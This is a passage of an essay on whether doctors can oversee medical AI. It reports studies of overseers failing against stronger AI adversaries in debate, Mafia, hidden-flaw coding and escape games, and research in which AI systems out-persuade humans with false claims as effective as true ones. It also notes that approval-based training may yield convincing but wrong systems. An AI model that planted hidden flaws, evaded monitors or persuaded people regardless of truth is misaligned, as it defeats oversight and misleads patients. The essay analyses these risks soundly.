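A player 400 points below therefore wins one game in 11. General ability doesn't translate directly into skill at a particular game, so the team fitted a separate relationship for each one. When the overseer's general ability was 400 points lower, they estimated these chances of success:

| Game | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden killer | 13.5% |
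| Finding a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Preventing an escape | 9.4% |

Debate looks much safer than the other games only because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. These estimates already assume the best use of intermediate overseers, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. Every check has to succeed, and three independent checks that each succeed 80% of the time will all succeed only about 51% of the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

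The effect of the gap also depends on the task. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the programming game, ability helped the attackers more, mainly because stronger systems more often wrote hidden flaws that worked, though those flaws were no harder to find. These were simplified games between AI systems from 2025 or earlier that were instructed to act as adversaries, so the percentages don't predict results in a hospital. The games do show that an overseer can fail badly against a stronger opponent even when its only job is to watch.

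### Relying on the machine's explanations

A doctor who depends on an AI system's own account of a case is in much the same position as a judge with a single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which judges relied on a single human adviser, and many of their errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An AI system could obscure evidence from a doctor in the same way.

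AI systems are also very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, the persuader tried to change someone's opinion of a British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who researched the issues in advance and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more. In a separate experiment, an AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did.

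The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the systems to replies of human length and speed, the systems made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People's suspicions that a persuader was making things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were false.

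The study measured opinions and donations, so it doesn't show how many errors a doctor would miss. Its participants had no duty to check anything, whereas a doctor has medical records and training to draw on. The AI systems in the study also had instructions to persuade people, which a system that explains a treatment may not have. However, developers who train a system on overseers' approval may teach it to be convincing whether or not it is right.

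An overseer who finds an explanation convincing therefore has only weak evidence that it is correct, and a longer explanation may make the problem worse. The hospital could have the doctor write down an opinion before reading the explanation, and limit the explanation to a few claims that the doctor can check against the records. The effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that wouldn't help a doctor who has to approve a treatment today.

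### Reckoning and judgment

Smith thinks better predictions would still leave out something important. His book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that current AI is excellent at "reckoning" but far from "judgment". In his talk *Reckoning and Judgment*, he describes reckoning as the calculative rationality that computers excel at, including systems that learn from data. The University of Toronto, where he taught, summarises judgment as "dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action."

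On Smith's account, a system with judgment knows its representations are about a world that could prove them wrong, and cares about getting that world right. A doctor with judgment will abandon a neat diagnosis when it doesn't fit the patient. A reckoning system may process the same diagnosis perfectly without any commitment to anything outside its own calculations. This account adds a commitment to truth to the context and stakes in Norbert's contrast. Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* explains that Smith doesn't think more computing power would remove the barrier, because the problem lies in how algorithms engage with the world.

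One objection is that nobody can test for this commitment. If a machine noticed when its predictions failed and revised its model as well as the best doctor does, it is unclear what evidence could show that it was only reckoning. Alan Turing made a similar point in 1950 about people who demanded proof that a machine was conscious. He argued that we credit other people with thought because of how they behave. Smith could reasonably answer that the difference would eventually show in a situation outside the model. But that makes his claim empirical, and machines that get better at revising their models count against it.

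Another objection, much like Papert's to Dreyfus, is that many people don't meet the standard either. The insurance doctors who reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each claim were not exercising judgment, although they were capable of it. A hospital has to compare the system with the doctors it actually employs, working in the time they have.

I think the most useful objection is that Smith's definition combines ability with responsibility. A machine might become capable of "deliberative thought", but "ethical commitment and responsible action" also concern who will answer for a decision, and better performance doesn't settle that. Smith could therefore be right that someone else has to take responsibility for what machines do, even if he is wrong about their future abilities.

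### Who answers for the decision

If a treatment kills a patient, her family can sue the doctor, who may also lose their licence or feel guilty. Like the warning computer at Thule, a machine that chooses treatments has nothing to lose. This is a good reason to hold some person or organisation responsible for its decisions, but not necessarily to make a doctor approve every treatment. The law can hold a manufacturer liable for a faulty pacemaker even though nobody approves each pulse it delivers.

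*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) treats oversight as both understanding a process and controlling it. A doctor who signs decisions she can't evaluate has some control but no understanding. Her signature gives the patient's family someone to blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zones, but doesn't make the patient much safer. Having something to lose could make her more careful, but it wouldn't enable her to evaluate the decisions.

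*The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing companies' software agents, argues that unaided human oversight must fail because agents can behave in far more ways than a person can keep track of. This is a serious problem for someone who has to correct each action, but less so for someone who decides whether to use a medical system, sets its limits and can withdraw it when patients start to do badly. That person needs reliable figures on results, preferably from someone other than the system's maker, but doesn't need to be better at medicine than the system.

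### Who decides what the system is for

Suppose the system predicts that one cancer treatment would give a patient 14 months to live, mostly in hospital, and another nine months, mostly at home. Even if both predictions are perfect, they may not settle which treatment is better for her. Patients already make such choices with doctors who know far more medicine than they do, and few people think that knowledge gives the doctor the right to choose.

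The system might also predict what the patient would choose, perhaps very accurately, but a correct prediction isn't consent. A surgeon who operated on patients without asking would wrong them even if he was always right that they would have agreed. Someone who thinks only results matter could reject this and let the system choose whenever patients end up better off. This is a moral disagreement, so experiments on accuracy can't resolve it.

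The patient's right to choose has limits, because her choice may use a bed that someone else needs. In that case the hospital or the public has to choose a rule for weighing one patient against another. The system can predict the effects of each rule, but its knowledge doesn't give it the authority to decide for the public or for the patient.

Of the four reasons for oversight, this one depends least on what the machine knows. It requires people to set the system's goals and be able to change them, but not to approve every decision. Setting the goals once isn't enough, because people leave things out when they state a goal in advance. A hospital that told the system to maximise survival might realise only after the first complaints that it also wanted patients to be able to go home.

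A system could undermine this right through persuasion, even if no one formally takes it away. If the hospital built the system to maximise survival, and the system writes the only description of the two treatments that the patient sees, she may choose the 14 months because of how the system described the treatments. The hospital could instead ask a doctor with no preference between the treatments to describe them to her.
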